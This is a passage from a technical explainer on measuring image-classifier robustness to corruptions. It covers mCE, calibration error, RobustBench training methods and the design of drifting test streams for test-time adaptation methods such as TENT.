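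| B | 3 | 35 | 6 | 20.5 | 55 | 70 |

For model A, the corruption errors are 24/50 = 0.48 and 12/15 = 0.80, which average 0.64. The relative corruption errors are (24 − 8)/(50 − 10) = 0.40 and (12 − 8)/(15 − 10) = 0.80, which average 0.60.

Model B has lower clean error and mCE, and model A has lower mean corrupted error and relative mCE. All four measures are valid. B's error on bright images is half of A's, which lowers its mCE substantially because the reference makes few errors there. A makes far fewer errors than B under noise, where errors are more common, so its mean corrupted error is lower.

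Which model is better in practice depends on how often noise occurs. If a share *w* of the images are noisy and the rest are clean, A's error rate is 24*w* + 8(1 − *w*) percent and B's is 35*w* + 3(1 − *w*) percent. These are equal at *w* = 5/16, so B is better for a camera that produces noisy images less than about 31% of the time, and A is better above that.

### What an average hides

A method that raises accuracy by 25 points on each of the three noise types and does nothing for the other twelve raises the average by 5 points, the same as a method that adds 5 points to all fifteen. The first method may be useless for a camera in fog, and the difference between the two is visible only in results reported by corruption type.

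Results by type also show when a method helps with some corruptions but hurts with others. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a denoising program on ImageNet-C images before classifying them, and ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the program probably also removed fine detail from images without noise, and that this slight blurring outweighed the gains on noisy images.

Results by severity matter because a model can lead on clean images but fall behind at even the mildest corruption. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* compares small transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. One of its two new designs, RFF-CGP, had 73.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 71.5% for a standard transformer. At severity 1, RFF-CGP had 66.4% and the standard transformer 68.1%, and RFF-CGP stayed behind through severity 5.

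Evaluations should report accuracy in the worst condition as well as the average. The standard WideResNet-28-10 averages 73.46%, but its accuracy in the hardest condition of Guha Majumdar and Saha's test was only 27.08%, so someone who must guarantee a minimum level of performance cannot rely on the average. *RobustBench* publishes accuracy by corruption type and severity alongside its averages, so readers can look up the worst condition for many models.

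An average from a single training run also depends partly on chance. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained a network three times with standard adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attacker. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C averaged 76.10%, with a standard deviation of 1.77 points, which is larger than the improvements many papers claim.

### Calibration

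An error rate treats a wrong answer given with 51% confidence the same as one given with 99%. For a system that hands doubtful cases to a person, the difference is important. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 60% of its predictions with confidence 0.6 are right. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, write this as

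$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where ŷ is the predicted class and p̂ is its softmax probability. Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the *N* predictions into *M* bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin *B*ₘ:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\operatorname{acc}(B_m) - \operatorname{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

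For example, 100 predictions might fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them (85%) are right. The second has 40 with an average confidence of 0.65, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier that always predicts the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. On CIFAR-10, it would give every class a probability of 0.1 and have an accuracy of 10% and an ECE of zero. They therefore also report scores that penalize such uninformative predictions, including the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct class.

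Ovadia and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on clean CIFAR-10 and tested them on 80 conditions, made up of sixteen corruption types at five severities. They compared an ordinary network with several remedies for overconfidence. The cheapest is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant *T* before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/T}}$$

A *T* above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the predicted class. Researchers choose *T* on clean validation images. Dropout, another remedy, randomly switches off parts of the network and averages many predictions. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, ten in this case. The table shows how the ECE varied over the corrupted conditions:

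| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling cut the median ECE by more than half, but the ECE was still 0.180 or more in a quarter of the conditions. A *T* fitted to clean images corrects overconfidence on those images, but heavily corrupted images need a larger *T*. The ensemble performed best in the hard conditions. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's size alone does not explain its advantage. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

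Newer methods lower calibration error, but it still rises with corruption severity. In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, the standard transformer's ECE rose from 0.065 on clean images to 0.209 at severity 5, where its accuracy was 50.3%. If all of that error is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 71%. The model with the lowest ECE on clean images rose from 0.025 to 0.161, while the new RFF-GPA design rose from 0.046 to 0.160, so the first model's large advantage on clean images had disappeared by severity 5. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports the same trend on CIFAR-100-C for every method. Its adaptive form of temperature scaling had the lowest ECE at every severity, and ordinary temperature scaling did especially badly under strong noise.

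Zhang and colleagues try to prevent overconfidence during training. They argue that corruption mostly alters fine detail, so they remove fine detail from some of the training images and push the network to rely on shapes. When a training step would harm calibration on clean images, they remove the harmful part of the step. They report better calibration on both synthetic and real shifts. However, their filter splits an image into 8 × 8 blocks and rounds the frequency content of each block using scaled JPEG tables. These are the lossy steps of JPEG compression, one of the fifteen corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, so part of any gain on that benchmark comes from training on similar corruption.

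Classifiers can also be underconfident. *RobustBench* found this on clean images for most networks trained to resist one common kind of attack, with an average ECE of 21%, compared with 4% for the standard network.

Some users need confidence scores only to rank predictions correctly, so that the system can reject the least certain ones. Sournac and colleagues measure this with AUGRC, which averages, over all possible cut-offs, the share of images that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong. In one comparison on CIFAR-10-C, TRADES-AWP, a newer form of adversarial training, had higher accuracy than the standard form (76.71% against 75.31%) but a worse AUGRC (6.65 against 6.05, where lower is better). The newer model made fewer errors, but they ranked higher in confidence relative to its correct answers. Sournac and colleagues' own method improved both figures, to 78.84% and 5.32, so accuracy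 and ranking can improve together.

### The leaderboard and the training behind it

Changes in training alone have removed most of the errors that corruption causes on CIFAR-10-C. The RobustBench leaderboard lists 23 entries for this benchmark, most of them from 2021 and 2022. Its rules exclude models with random outputs and models that run an optimization for each prediction, which keeps out many adaptive methods. These are some of the entries:

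| Rank | Training | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensemble of pruned networks | WideResNet-18-2 | 96.56 | 92.78 |
| 2 | NoisyMix | WideResNet-28-4 | 96.73 | 92.78 |
| 3 | Adversarial augmentations | ResNet-50 | 94.93 | 92.17 |
| 4 | AugMix with pruning | WideResNet-18-2 | 96.66 | 90.94 |
| 7 | AugMix | ResNeXt-29 | 95.83 | 89.09 |
| 12 | Adversarial training | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.74 | 88.23 |
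| 15 | Gaussian noise in half of each batch | PreActResNet-18 | 93.24 | 85.04 |
| 23 | Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 73.46 |

The two leading entries have an error rate of 7.22% on corrupted images, compared with 26.54% for the ordinary network, and are also more accurate on clean images.

Most of the gains come from data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. AugMix applies several short chains of simple operations to an image, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results with the original. It also adds a penalty when the network gives different answers for different versions of one image. If *p*¹, *p*² and *p*³ are the output probabilities for the original and two altered copies, and *m* is their average, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

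$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{c=1}^{10} p^i_c \log\frac{p^i_c}{m_c},$$

which is zero only when all three outputs agree. The penalty is expensive because the network has to process three images in place of one.

Mixup blends two different training images and their labels. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog", which discourages abrupt changes in the output between one image and another. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its penalty with Mixup and random noise, and applies the mixing and noise to the network's internal signals as well as the pixels. The third entry uses image-processing networks to produce altered images that the classifier is likely to misclassify. The pruned entries are networks with 95% of their connections removed, and the leading one averages several such networks.

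Because the entries use different networks, the leaderboard cannot show how much of a score comes from the training method. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, compared methods on one design, a WideResNet-28-4:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.61 | 71.55 |
| Random erasing | 95.87 | 72.86 |
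| Mixup and CutMix | 96.57 | 74.61 |
| Random erasing and noise | 95.79 | 85.01 |
| AugMix | 95.82 | 86.57 |
| TrivialAugment | 96.83 | 87.10 |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 96.83 | 91.71 |
| NoisyMix | 96.65 | 92.35 |

Random erasing blanks out part of an image, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen operation at a random strength. Mixup and CutMix together raise accuracy on clean images by 2 points and on corrupted images by only 3. TrivialAugment raises clean accuracy by about the same amount but corrupted accuracy by more than 15 points, so high clean accuracy does not guarantee high corrupted accuracy.

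Siedel and colleagues' own method, Stylized Synthetic Augmentation, adds computer-generated pictures and painting styles. They start from a million synthetic images made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In each pass through the data, about half the training images are synthetic, but the total number stays the same. They then repaint some of the images in the style of a random painting from a set of 1,000. An encoder network turns the image and the painting into internal signals *c* and *s*, and the method gives the image's signals the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's:

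$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c - \mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

A decoder turns the result back into a picture with the old shapes and new textures. TrivialAugment supplies further variation.

The repainted pictures look much less like real photographs. Repainting every image in the CIFAR-10 set raises its FID, a standard measure of the distance between synthetic and real images, from 2.52 to 52.03. Training on partly repainted sets still works better. Siedel and colleagues suggest that synthetic images have good shapes but slightly wrong textures, and that repainting keeps the network from learning those textures. In their tests on CIFAR-100-C, synthetic images alone raised accuracy from 48.84% to 51.96%, style transfer alone to 62.27%, and TrivialAugment alone to 65.87%. All three together raised it to 71.56%.

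On CIFAR-10, the best version of the style-transfer method also uses random erasing and noise. After 600 passes through the data, it reached 97.01% on clean images and 93.54% on the fifteen corruption types, which is above every entry in the leaderboard table. NoisyMix reached 92.80%, 0.74 points lower, when the researchers trained it for equally long. They report the best of three runs, which makes a lead of this size less certain. The lead is much larger on the corrupted version of TinyImageNet, a harder data set with more classes, at 50.15% against 41.31%. Style transfer makes each pass through the data take about 2.7 times as long as ordinary training.

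Some high scores come from training on corruptions similar to those in the test. RobustBench warns that its fifteenth-place entry trained on Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions. NoisyMix also trains with noise but carries no such warning, so readers have to check its paper to see how similar the noise is. Siedel and colleagues excluded every noise type in the test set, but adding other kinds of noise to random erasing still raised accuracy on corrupted images from 72.86% to 85.01%, about the same as the fifteenth-place entry. A rule against training on the exact test corruptions therefore still allows training on very similar ones, and a separate test is needed to measure how far the gains carry over to other kinds of corruption.

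## Arranging corrupted images into a drifting stream

The order of the images matters when a model adapts during the test, when an alarm has to detect change, and when a tester measures how steady a classifier's predictions are as an image slowly changes. Researchers have built several kinds of sequence for these purposes, and these sequences often differ in more ways than their names indicate.

### Short sequences of a single photograph

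Hendrycks and Dietterich released CIFAR-10-P (P for perturbation) together with CIFAR-10-C. It is the small version of their ImageNet-P, and at 18.3 gigabytes it is about six times the size of CIFAR-10-C. Each sequence shows one test photograph that changes slightly from frame to frame. ImageNet-P sequences have more than 30 frames.

Six of the ten main perturbation types (Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow and brightness) resemble types in CIFAR-10-C, and the other four slide, rotate, tilt or scale the photograph. In most types, each frame is an altered copy of the one before it, so a sliding photograph moves one pixel further each time. But in the two noise types, the first frame is the clean photograph, and each later frame is that clean photograph with fresh, faint noise added.

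Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier by its flip probability, the share of transitions between neighbouring frames at which its prediction changes. A set of *m* sequences with *n* frames each has *m*(*n* − 1) transitions, so for one perturbation type

$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{\text{number of changed predictions}}{m(n-1)}.$$

For noise, the count compares each later frame with the clean first frame, because neighbouring noise frames have no special connection.

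Suppose a classifier labels six frames cat, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat. The prediction changes in two of the five transitions, so the flip probability is 2/5 = 0.4. For a noise sequence, the flip probability would instead be the fraction of later frames whose label differs from the first frame's, which here is 1/5 = 0.2.

On the scaling sequences of ImageNet-P, ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6%, so its prediction changes nearly five times on average over 30 transitions. Dividing this probability by AlexNet's 23.53% gives a flip rate of 66%. Like the corruption error, the flip rate puts perturbation types of different difficulty on a common scale.

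Flip probability measures only how steady predictions are. It uses no labels, so a classifier that predicts "frog" for every frame gets a perfect score of zero. Two networks can also rank in opposite orders on steadiness and corruption robustness. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

CIFAR-10-P is a poor substitute for a drifting stream, because its perturbations are so small that even the last frame looks much like a clean photograph. Flip probability also barely reflects a slow decline in accuracy. A classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" halfway through a 31-frame sequence and stays there has a flip probability of only 3.3%, although it is wrong on about half the frames.

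### The abrupt stream

The most common stream for testing adaptation joins the corruption types end to end at full strength. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, took the standard WideResNet-28 from RobustBench and showed it all 10,000 test photographs with Gaussian noise at severity 5. Then came the same photographs with shot noise, and so on through the fifteen types to JPEG compression, which makes

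$$15 \times 10{,}000 = 150{,}000 \text{ images.}$$

Earlier tests usually reset the model to its source version for each corruption type. In this stream, the model gets no signal when the type changes, and it carries what it has learned, including its mistakes, into the next type. The stream therefore tests how well a model handles sudden, unannounced changes, such as when a car leaves a tunnel and its camera is overexposed, a real case described by Wang, Fink and colleagues.

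The stream's difficulty also varies sharply from one corruption to the next. In the usual order, fog, brightness and contrast follow one another, and the unadapted network's error rates on them are 26.0%, 9.3% and 46.7%. An adapting model's error will probably also rise between brightness and contrast, but that rise is weak evidence that its adaptation is failing.

A single fixed order also ties each corruption type to one position. JPEG compression always comes last, so a high error there could come from the compression or from damage caused by adapting to the previous 140,000 images. Averaging over several orders separates the two. Wang, Fink and colleagues used ten orders for ImageNet-C but only one for CIFAR-10-C.

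The photographs are in the same order in every released file, so a stream taken directly from the files repeats the same sequence of photographs and correct labels fifteen times. Shuffling each block separately removes this repeated order.

### The gradual stream

Wang, Fink and colleagues also built a gradual stream from the same files. Each corruption type starts at severity 1, rises one level at a time to severity 5, and falls back the same way to severity 1 before the next type begins. They averaged their results over ten random orders of the types. Roy, Moulick and colleagues still used this schedule in *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), where they tested their method on both the abrupt and the gradual stream.

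Each type takes nine steps, so the whole stream has 15 × 9 = 135. The mean severity is

$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5+4+3+2+1}{9} = \frac{25}{9} \approx 2.8.$$

If every step uses all 10,000 photographs, the stream has 1.35 million images and each photograph appears 135 times. Many of these appearances are exact repeats, because CIFAR-10-C has only 75 conditions and the 60 at severities 1 to 4 occur twice, once as severity rises and once as it falls. An adapting model would therefore process 600,000 of the 750,000 corrupted images twice.

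The paper does not state how many photographs make up a step. The instructions for Wang, Fink and colleagues' code list a separate script for the gradual stream but don't give the number either. Anyone reproducing the stream has to take it from the script and should report it.

Published error rates do confirm the mix of severities. The standard network's error rate is 26.54% over all 75 conditions and 43.5% at severity 5, so it must average about 22.3% over severities 1 to 4. Eight of the nine steps are at those severities, which gives an expected error for the gradual stream of

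$$\frac{8 \times 22.3 + 43.5}{9} \approx 24.7\%.$$

Wang, Fink and colleagues report 24.8% for the unadapted network, and Roy and colleagues report 24.7%. A random sample of photographs at each step would give nearly the same figure, so the agreement does not establish the step length.

Step length can decide which method looks better. Roy and colleagues varied the number of images per corruption type in an abrupt ImageNet-C stream. Their own method made fewer errors than a competing method when each type had up to 7,500 images, but more errors when each had 10,000 or more.

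### Why small steps can help

Many adaptation methods use self-training, in which a model trains on its own predictions as labels. This works only while most of the predictions are right. In *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022), Marsden, Döbler and Yang build on earlier work by Kumar and colleagues to explain that a model can follow a large shift if the shift arrives in small enough steps.

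In a simplified example, a classifier separates cats from dogs using a single measurement, which starts at −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. The classifier's boundary is at 0, and the drift adds 0.6 to every measurement at each step.

1. After one step the cats are at −0.4 and the dogs at 1.6. The old boundary still labels them all correctly.
2. The model learns from these labels and moves its boundary to the new midpoint, 0.6.
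3. After another step the cats are at 0.2 and the dogs at 2.2. The updated boundary still separates them.

If the whole shift of 1.2 came at once, both classes would lie above the model's boundary of 0. The model would label every image "dog" and have no correctly labelled cat to learn from. When a stream shifts abruptly, Marsden and colleagues create the intermediate steps artificially. One of their two techniques blends labelled training images with the incoming test images.

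In CIFAR-10-C, however, a small change in severity can still cause a large change in error rate. In the *MEMO* figures quoted earlier, switching from brightness to glass blur, both at severity 1, raises the error rate by 29.5 points. That is more than any increase between neighbouring severities of one type, and a gradual stream can make this switch in a single step. Inserting clean images between the two types would not help much, because the network also does well on clean images. Introducing glass blur smoothly would require versions milder than severity 1, which the released files do not contain.

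### Smoothness, length and difficulty change together

It is tempting to read the difference between a method's scores on the abrupt and gradual streams as the effect of smoothness. But the streams differ in several other ways:

| Property | Abrupt stream | Gradual stream with full steps |
|---|---|---|
| Severity at a change of type | 5 | 1 |
| Mean severity | 5 | 2.8 |
| Error of the unadapted network | 43.5% | 24.7% |
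| Total images | 150,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Appearances of each photograph | 15 | 135 |

A method could score better on the gradual stream just because most of the images are easier. The stream also gives the method nine times as many images to learn from, which might help it or might give its errors more time to build up.

Scoring only the severity-5 steps of the gradual stream makes the scored images equally hard, because those steps contain the same 150,000 images as the abrupt stream. But the model has seen many more images by the time it reaches most of them in the gradual stream, so a difference in error could come from the smoother drift or from adapting to the additional images.

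With 1,111 photographs per step, the gradual stream has 135 × 1,111 = 149,985 images, almost exactly as many as the abrupt one. The gradual stream's images are still easier on average than those in the abrupt stream.

The cleanest control is to shuffle the 135 steps of the gradual stream. The shuffled stream has the same images, length and mean severity, but it can jump from fog at severity 4 to pixelation at severity 2. If a method does better on the ordered stream than on several shuffled ones, the order of the steps must be the reason. Part of the benefit may still come from keeping the nine steps of each corruption type together, rather than from smooth changes in severity. Shuffling the severities within each type, while leaving the types in sequence, would separate the two effects.

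### Continuously Changing Corruptions

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, designed a stream whose difficulty, speed of change and length can be set separately. The abrupt ImageNet-C stream has 750,000 images when each corruption type uses all 50,000 validation photographs, but they found this too short to show whether some methods eventually fail. Its difficulty also varied so much between corruption types that results fluctuated from run to run. All its changes were sudden, whereas some real changes, such as dust building up on a camera, are gradual.

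Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruption types to every image. As one fades, the other grows. *CCC*, the abstract of a presentation of the benchmark, describes the result as random walks through the corruption types. Four values define the damage at any moment,

$$(c_1, s_1, c_2, s_2),$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two types and *s*₁ and *s*₂ their severities. The program applies *c*₁ first and *c*₂ on top of it. Severities run from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and Press and colleagues obtained the new levels by interpolating between the settings of the original five.

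To control difficulty, they first measured it. Each severity has 21 possible levels, so a pair of types has 21 × 21 = 441 combinations. The order of the two types matters, which gives 15 × 14 = 210 pairs. For every combination they corrupted 5,000 photographs and recorded the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50:

$$210 \times 441 \times 5{,}000 \approx 463 \text{ million images.}$$

The results form a map of difficulty for each pair. A path across the map starts with *c*₁ alone and ends with *c*₂ alone, and each move either lowers *s*₁ by 0.25 or raises *s*₂ by 0.25. The program picks the permitted path whose average accuracy is closest to a target. Then *c*₂ becomes the fading type, and the program draws a new type at random to replace it.

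The target accuracies are 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. The stream's speed depends on whether it shows 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each point of the path. Each combination of difficulty and speed has three random orders of corruption types, which gives 27 runs of 7.5 million images each. An average path in CCC-Medium has 33.9 points, so at the middle speed a transition takes about 68,000 images and a run contains about 110 transitions.

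Every path in CCC-Hard has exactly 41 points, the most possible, with 20 moves to lower one corruption type from severity 5 and 20 to raise the other to severity 5. The paths always start and end at severity 5 because accuracy as low as 2% is so hard to reach.

The difficulty of CCC is only roughly constant. In Roy and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 still classified 58.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly under brightness at severity 5. Accuracy must therefore be well above 34% where a path begins or ends with brightness alone, and harder points elsewhere have to bring the average down. The calibration also relies on a single network, although Press and colleagues report that the accuracy of unadapted vision transformers, a different kind of network, was stable on CCC too.

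### A short path, step by step

The following map for a change from Gaussian noise to fog uses invented accuracies (in percent) and covers only severities up to 0.5. The target accuracy is 80%.

| Noise severity | Fog 0 | Fog 0.25 | Fog 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 76 | 71 |
| 0.25 | 87 | 81 | 78 |
| 0 | 94 | 88 | 80 |

The path starts in the upper left corner, with noise alone at severity 0.5. Reducing the noise would raise accuracy to 87%, and adding fog would lower it to 76%, which is closer to 80%. Continuing in this way gives five points:

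| Point | Move | Noise | Fog | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0.5 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | Add fog | 0.5 | 0.25 | 76 |
| 3 | Reduce noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 81 |
| 4 | Add fog | 0.25 | 0.5 | 78 |
| 5 | Reduce noise | 0 | 0.5 | 80 |

The path's average is 79%, which is closer to the target than the average of any other permitted path on this small map. At 1,000 images per point, the transition takes 5,000 images.

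Without the calibration, a route between the same two corners could make the images much easier or harder along the way. Removing all the noise before adding any fog would take accuracy through 80, 87, 94, 88 and 80%, with a stretch of clean images in the middle. CCC rules this route out because its paths end as soon as the old corruption is gone. Adding all the fog before removing any noise would take accuracy through 80, 76, 71, 78 and 80%.

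### What a CIFAR-10 version would require

A CIFAR-10 version of CCC would need new images, since the released files contain neither combined corruptions nor fractional severities. Interpolation is simple for some types, such as Gaussian noise, which has σ = 0.06 at severity 2 and 0.08 at severity 3, so severity 2.25 would have σ = 0.065. Glass blur is harder because its program swaps pixels in one round at severity 3 and two at severity 4, and the number of rounds must be whole. The designer could blend the images from one and two rounds, or accept a jump between them.

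Calibration with 5,000 photographs per combination would again take 463 million images, more than 600 times as many as the main part of CIFAR-10-C, but this would be feasible because each image is tiny. Using 1,000 photographs would cut the total to 93 million but, at an accuracy of 75%, would raise the standard error of each entry in the map from 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

The target accuracies would also have to change. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so 2% makes no sense as a target. More importantly, each path starts and ends with a single corruption, and some types are too mild to lower accuracy much on their own. The standard network's accuracy at severity 5 is 90.7% for brightness, 74.9% for snow and 74.0% for fog. A target of 75% would suit every type except brightness, which the designer could drop or extend beyond severity 5. A much harder CIFAR-10 stream would need stronger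 settings for several types.

The small number of photographs is a more basic limit. A run of 7.5 million images would show each of the 10,000 test photographs 750 times, compared with about 150 times for each ImageNet validation photograph in CCC. Press and colleagues crop and flip their images at random to add variety. A CIFAR-10 version could do the same, though a 32 × 32 image leaves less room for cropping. They argue for ImageNet-sized tests, partly because a method that failed on CCC did not collapse on a very long CIFAR-10-C stream.

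### Recurring streams

A recurring stream repeats the same conditions, so a change in a model's error on a condition from one cycle to the next shows how adaptation has affected the model in between. A fixed model provides the baseline, since its error stays the same in every cycle if the images are the same.

Wang, Fink and colleagues built a recurring stream from real driving photographs for a task in which the model labels every pixel. Each cycle has 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, in that order, and the cycle repeats ten times, for 16,000 images in total. They wanted to imitate a vehicle that returns to familiar surroundings and to test whether the model forgets what it knew.

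Other recurring streams are designed to make models fail. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* repeats a cycle of four ImageNet-C corruption types 20 times, using only types on which the source model's accuracy is below 10%. These are presumably the three noise types and contrast, based on the error rates in Roy and colleagues. Press and colleagues repeated the abrupt CIFAR-10-C stream until the model had processed 100 million images, or about 667 cycles of 150,000 images each.

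If a model's error falls from one cycle to the next, the model may have become better at handling fog, or it may have become used to these particular foggy photographs. Using new photographs in each cycle separates the two explanations. For example, a tester could divide the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs into ten groups of 1,000, with equal numbers from each class, and use a different group in each of ten cycles. Scores would be noisier, and even a fixed model's error would vary slightly between cycles, so the tester would also need to report the fixed model's error for each cycle.

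Real conditions also recur in combination. Marsden and colleagues made CarlaTTA, a set of simulated driving sequences in which the sun, fog and rain change gradually. One sequence runs through several overlapping cycles of day, night and weather, which produces conditions absent from the single cycles, such as lights reflected on a wet road at night. In another, the car drives from the city onto a highway, which changes how often each kind of object appears and so adds a label shift to the covariate shift.

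### Choosing a design

A stream's designer also decides how to mix images within a batch. The streams above normally keep the same condition, or the same pair of corruptions, for many batches. *Universal Test Time Adaptation Through Weight Ensembling Diversity Weighting and Prior* (Marsden, 2024) considers streams that mix several kinds of shift. Recomputing the batch-normalization statistics helps little on these streams because no single mean and variance fits all the images. Neighbouring images can also show related objects, as in the time-correlated streams in *Robust Test Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, 2023).

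The table compares four of the streams by the six choices used to build them. A paper that reports results on its own stream should state all six, because each can change the score.

| Choice | Abrupt CIFAR-10-C | Gradual CIFAR-10-C | CCC | Recurring driving stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | One fixed order of 15 types | Ten random orders of 15 types | Random walks through 15 types, three per setting | Fog, night, rain, snow |
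| Step length | 10,000 images per type | Not stated in the paper; at most 10,000 different photographs per step | 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per point | 400 images per condition |
| Smoothness | Type changes at severity 5 | Whole severity steps; type changes at severity 1 | Steps of 0.25 with two overlapping types | Sudden changes |
| Difficulty | Severity 5; varies widely by type | Mean severity 2.8; rises and falls | Average held near 34%, 17% or 2% accuracy | Set by the real photographs |
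| Repetition | Each type once; each photograph 15 times | Severities 1 to 4 twice per type; each photograph 135 times with full steps | Types return at random; each photograph about 150 times | Whole cycle ten times |
| Total length | 150,000 images | 1.35 million images with full steps | 7.5 million images per run | 16,000 images |

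## Testing a model that adapts during the test

To test an adapting model, a researcher feeds it a stream one batch at a time and repeats five steps:

1. A batch of images arrives without labels.
2. The model predicts a class for each image.
3. The researcher checks the predictions against the labels, which stay hidden from the model, and records the errors.
4. The model updates itself from the images alone.
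5. The updated model goes on to the next batch.

The usual score is the online error. For a stream of *T* batches with *n* images each,

$$\text{online error} = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_{t,i}) \neq y_{t,i}\big],$$

where θₜ₋₁ stands for the weights after the model has learned from the first *t* − 1 batches, and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With 200 images per batch, a common size for CIFAR-10-C, the abrupt stream of 150,000 images has 750 batches, and the model makes 50 updates per corruption type.

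Some published results do not follow this order. In their CIFAR-10-C test, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues let the model adapt to the images first and then classified them again. Their 14.3% error at severity 5, for a 26-layer network, is therefore not comparable with online errors.

### Resetting the model or carrying it forward

In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) distinguish tests by whether the model returns to its source weights after every batch, after every condition, or never. On ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 5, they found that TENT, the entropy-minimization method of Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, had an error of 85.4% when reset after every batch and 71.6% when reset only at the end of the condition. Recomputing the batch statistics without learning gave 84.5%, so TENT's learning reduced error only when it could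 build up over many batches.

A reset before each condition also signals to the method exactly when the damage changes, and guarantees that all the images until the next reset have the same kind of damage. It also erases whatever the model has wrongly learned. A camera in use gets no such signal when fog turns to rain. Its operator would need an alarm to detect the change, and alarms can be late or wrong.

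Results with resets are still useful because they show how well a method handles one steady condition and do not depend on the order of the corruption types. But they come from fifteen short tests of 10,000 images each and cannot show what happens when a model carries its mistakes from one condition into the next.

### Batch-statistics adaptation

The simplest method only swaps the stored normalization statistics for those of the current batch. For an internal signal *a* with *m* values in the batch, it computes

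$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (a_j - \mu_B)^2.$$

In an image network, *m* counts every position in every image, so a layer at the full 32 × 32 resolution has 204,800 values per signal for a batch of 200 images. Values from the same image resemble one another, so together they provide much less information than 204,800 independent measurements would.

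Schneider and colleagues also proposed mixing the two sets of statistics. For the mean, the mixture is

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_B,$$

and the variance works the same way. *N* sets how much the stored values count. Niu and colleagues used *N* = *n* = 256, which weights both sources equally, while most tests on CIFAR-10-C use the batch values alone. Two results for "batch-norm adaptation" can therefore come from different methods.

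When the method uses only batch values, it discards its statistics after each batch, so resets don't affect it and it cannot accumulate errors. This makes it a good baseline, because any method that learns should at least outperform it.

### TENT

TENT uses the same batch statistics and adds a learning step. After it has predicted the classes in a batch, it averages the entropies of the predictions,

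$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(x_i),$$

and moves the scale γ and shift β of every normalization layer a small step in the direction that lowers *L*:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}.$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Tests on CIFAR-10-C often use 0.001 with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step. The update changes only γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's weights. It comes after the prediction, so it affects only later batches.

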